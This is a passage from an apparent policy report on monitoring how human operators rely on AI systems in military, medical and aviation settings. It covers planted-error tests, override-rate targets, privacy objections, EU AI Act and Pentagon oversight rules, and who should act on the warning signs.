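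Team leaders need to compare what operators say in interviews with how they behave. Since attachment is most likely to affect decisions with low stakes, leaders can look for repeated detours that spare one robot, or requests for a particular robot when others are available. They can also swap the robots from time to time and see who objects. Nobody has tested how well interviews and records of behaviour predict what an operator will do when she has to sacrifice a machine.

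### Objections to monitoring

**Surveillance.** A camera or heart-rate band collects data on far more than reliance, and may reveal illness or a private quarrel. An employer can avoid much of this intrusion by starting with work records and planted cases, which need no data about the body. If a camera is necessary, it can process images without storing them. EU vehicle rules require driver-attention systems to work in a closed loop, delete the data immediately after processing and keep it from third parties.

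Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as voice or heart rate, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawyers could dispute whether trust is an emotion, and monitoring a pilot might qualify under the safety exception. An office would have a harder time defending a system that tracked how its analysts felt about their software.

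**Defensive overriding.** If managers set a target for the override rate, operators will meet it. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 recommendations and overrides the 30 that are wrong and no others. If her hospital requires staff to override at least 5%, she must also reject 20 correct ones, and so makes 20 mistakes she would otherwise have avoided. A maximum override rate would instead push operators to accept errors. Managers can avoid both problems by never setting a target for the rate and by judging overrides only where the right answer is known.

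**Damage from planted errors.** An operator who knows that some errors are planted may start to doubt the machine. One planted error per 100 live cases raises the error rate she sees only from 3% to about 4%, but a striking false output could lower her trust by more than that rise justifies. The organisation should tell her in advance that it plants errors, reveal each one as soon as she has responded, and leave them out of the machine's reported accuracy.

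The more serious concern is that planted test items can endanger live work. A planted diagnosis might reach a patient's file, and a planted target might draw fire. A fictional weapon in an X-ray image is fairly safe because the screener can clear it and look at the real bag again. For systems that control weapons, the tests belong in replays of past missions or in a simulator, where nothing the operator approves can cause a strike. Operators will know that they are in a simulator, so the results will probably overstate how well they perform in live work.

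**Blaming operators for poor design.** Detailed records of operators' mistakes make it easy to overlook everyone else's. According to a Pentagon official quoted by NDTV, the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. If so, people are responsible for each strike, but that does not explain why they make mistakes. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Many teams worked in parallel, so staff may have had much longer to check each target, but if they did rush, commanders had set the pace.

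Monitoring can also protect operators from unfair blame. An operator who misses a planted error that nine colleagues catch may need coaching, but if eight of the ten miss it, the fault more likely lies in the display, the training or the workload. Christianson and colleagues note that a review of the Boeing 737 Max accidents recommended giving experts in human behaviour a central role in design, testing and certification. Such experts could also use monitoring records to change a display that misleads people.

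Operators will cooperate with monitoring only if the records are not used against them unfairly. The "just culture" principle in European law on reporting aviation incidents offers a model. It protects staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

### What the rules require

As of late 2026, legal duties cover training and the power to intervene, but they include little about measuring whether people use that power well. Some of the main duties do not yet apply.

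Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this requirement, citing the burden on smaller companies. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer can probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if its operators still miss most of the machine's errors.

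Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though general warnings about this bias have had little effect in experiments. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

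The 2026 regulation postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic program in 2027 and use it for years without these duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

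The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to civil aircraft. The 2026 amending regulation requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component, but it gives pilots and airlines no new duty to monitor reliance. Human oversight requirements will therefore reach aviation through later, more specific rules.

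The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That version, which appears in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

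A successor may already have replaced it. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Gallego (2026), a US senator, had warned the defence secretary about a rapid rewrite and asked how he would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgment over the use of force.

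The memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach national-security staff about AI's capabilities and limits. It bars suppliers from making material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should give commanders a chance to retrain operators before an update. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not require anyone to measure how operators rely on the system.

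### Who should act on a warning sign

Rules and records achieve little unless someone is responsible for acting on them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although guidelines from 2021 call for this. The office that helps teach those guidelines had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

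An organisation should decide in advance what test result will trigger a response. For example, it could review any operator who catches fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors. That threshold would wrongly flag about 1% of operators whose true catch rate is 90%, and would flag about 92% of those whose rate is 70%. Testing 100 operators with a 90% catch rate would produce about one false alarm per round, so the first response should be a conversation and a second test.

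| Warning sign | First thing to check | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator misses many planted errors | Whether colleagues miss the same ones | Her instructor | Practice with similar failures, then a new test |
| Most operators miss the same error | Whether the screen shows the evidence clearly | The system's designers | Change the display and warn every user |
| Acceptance changes after an update | Whether the machine's accuracy changed too | The manager responsible for the system | Test known cases and restore the old version if necessary |
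| The whole team accepts outputs faster | Workload and staffing | The commander or head of department | Reduce the number of cases or add staff |
| Overrides of right outputs rise | A recent visible error or a new target | The team's supervisor | Explain the error's cause and withdraw the target |
| One robot is always spared | Whether the team has a spare | The team leader | Talk to the operator and rotate the robots |

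The operator also needs authority to act, because she may notice trouble before these measures detect it. If a drone reports that it is on course but the camera shows otherwise, she should be able to stop using it at once and explain afterwards. A separate safety officer should be able to suspend the system across the whole organisation, since copies can share a fault. That officer should not answer to the manager whose deadlines depend on keeping the system running.
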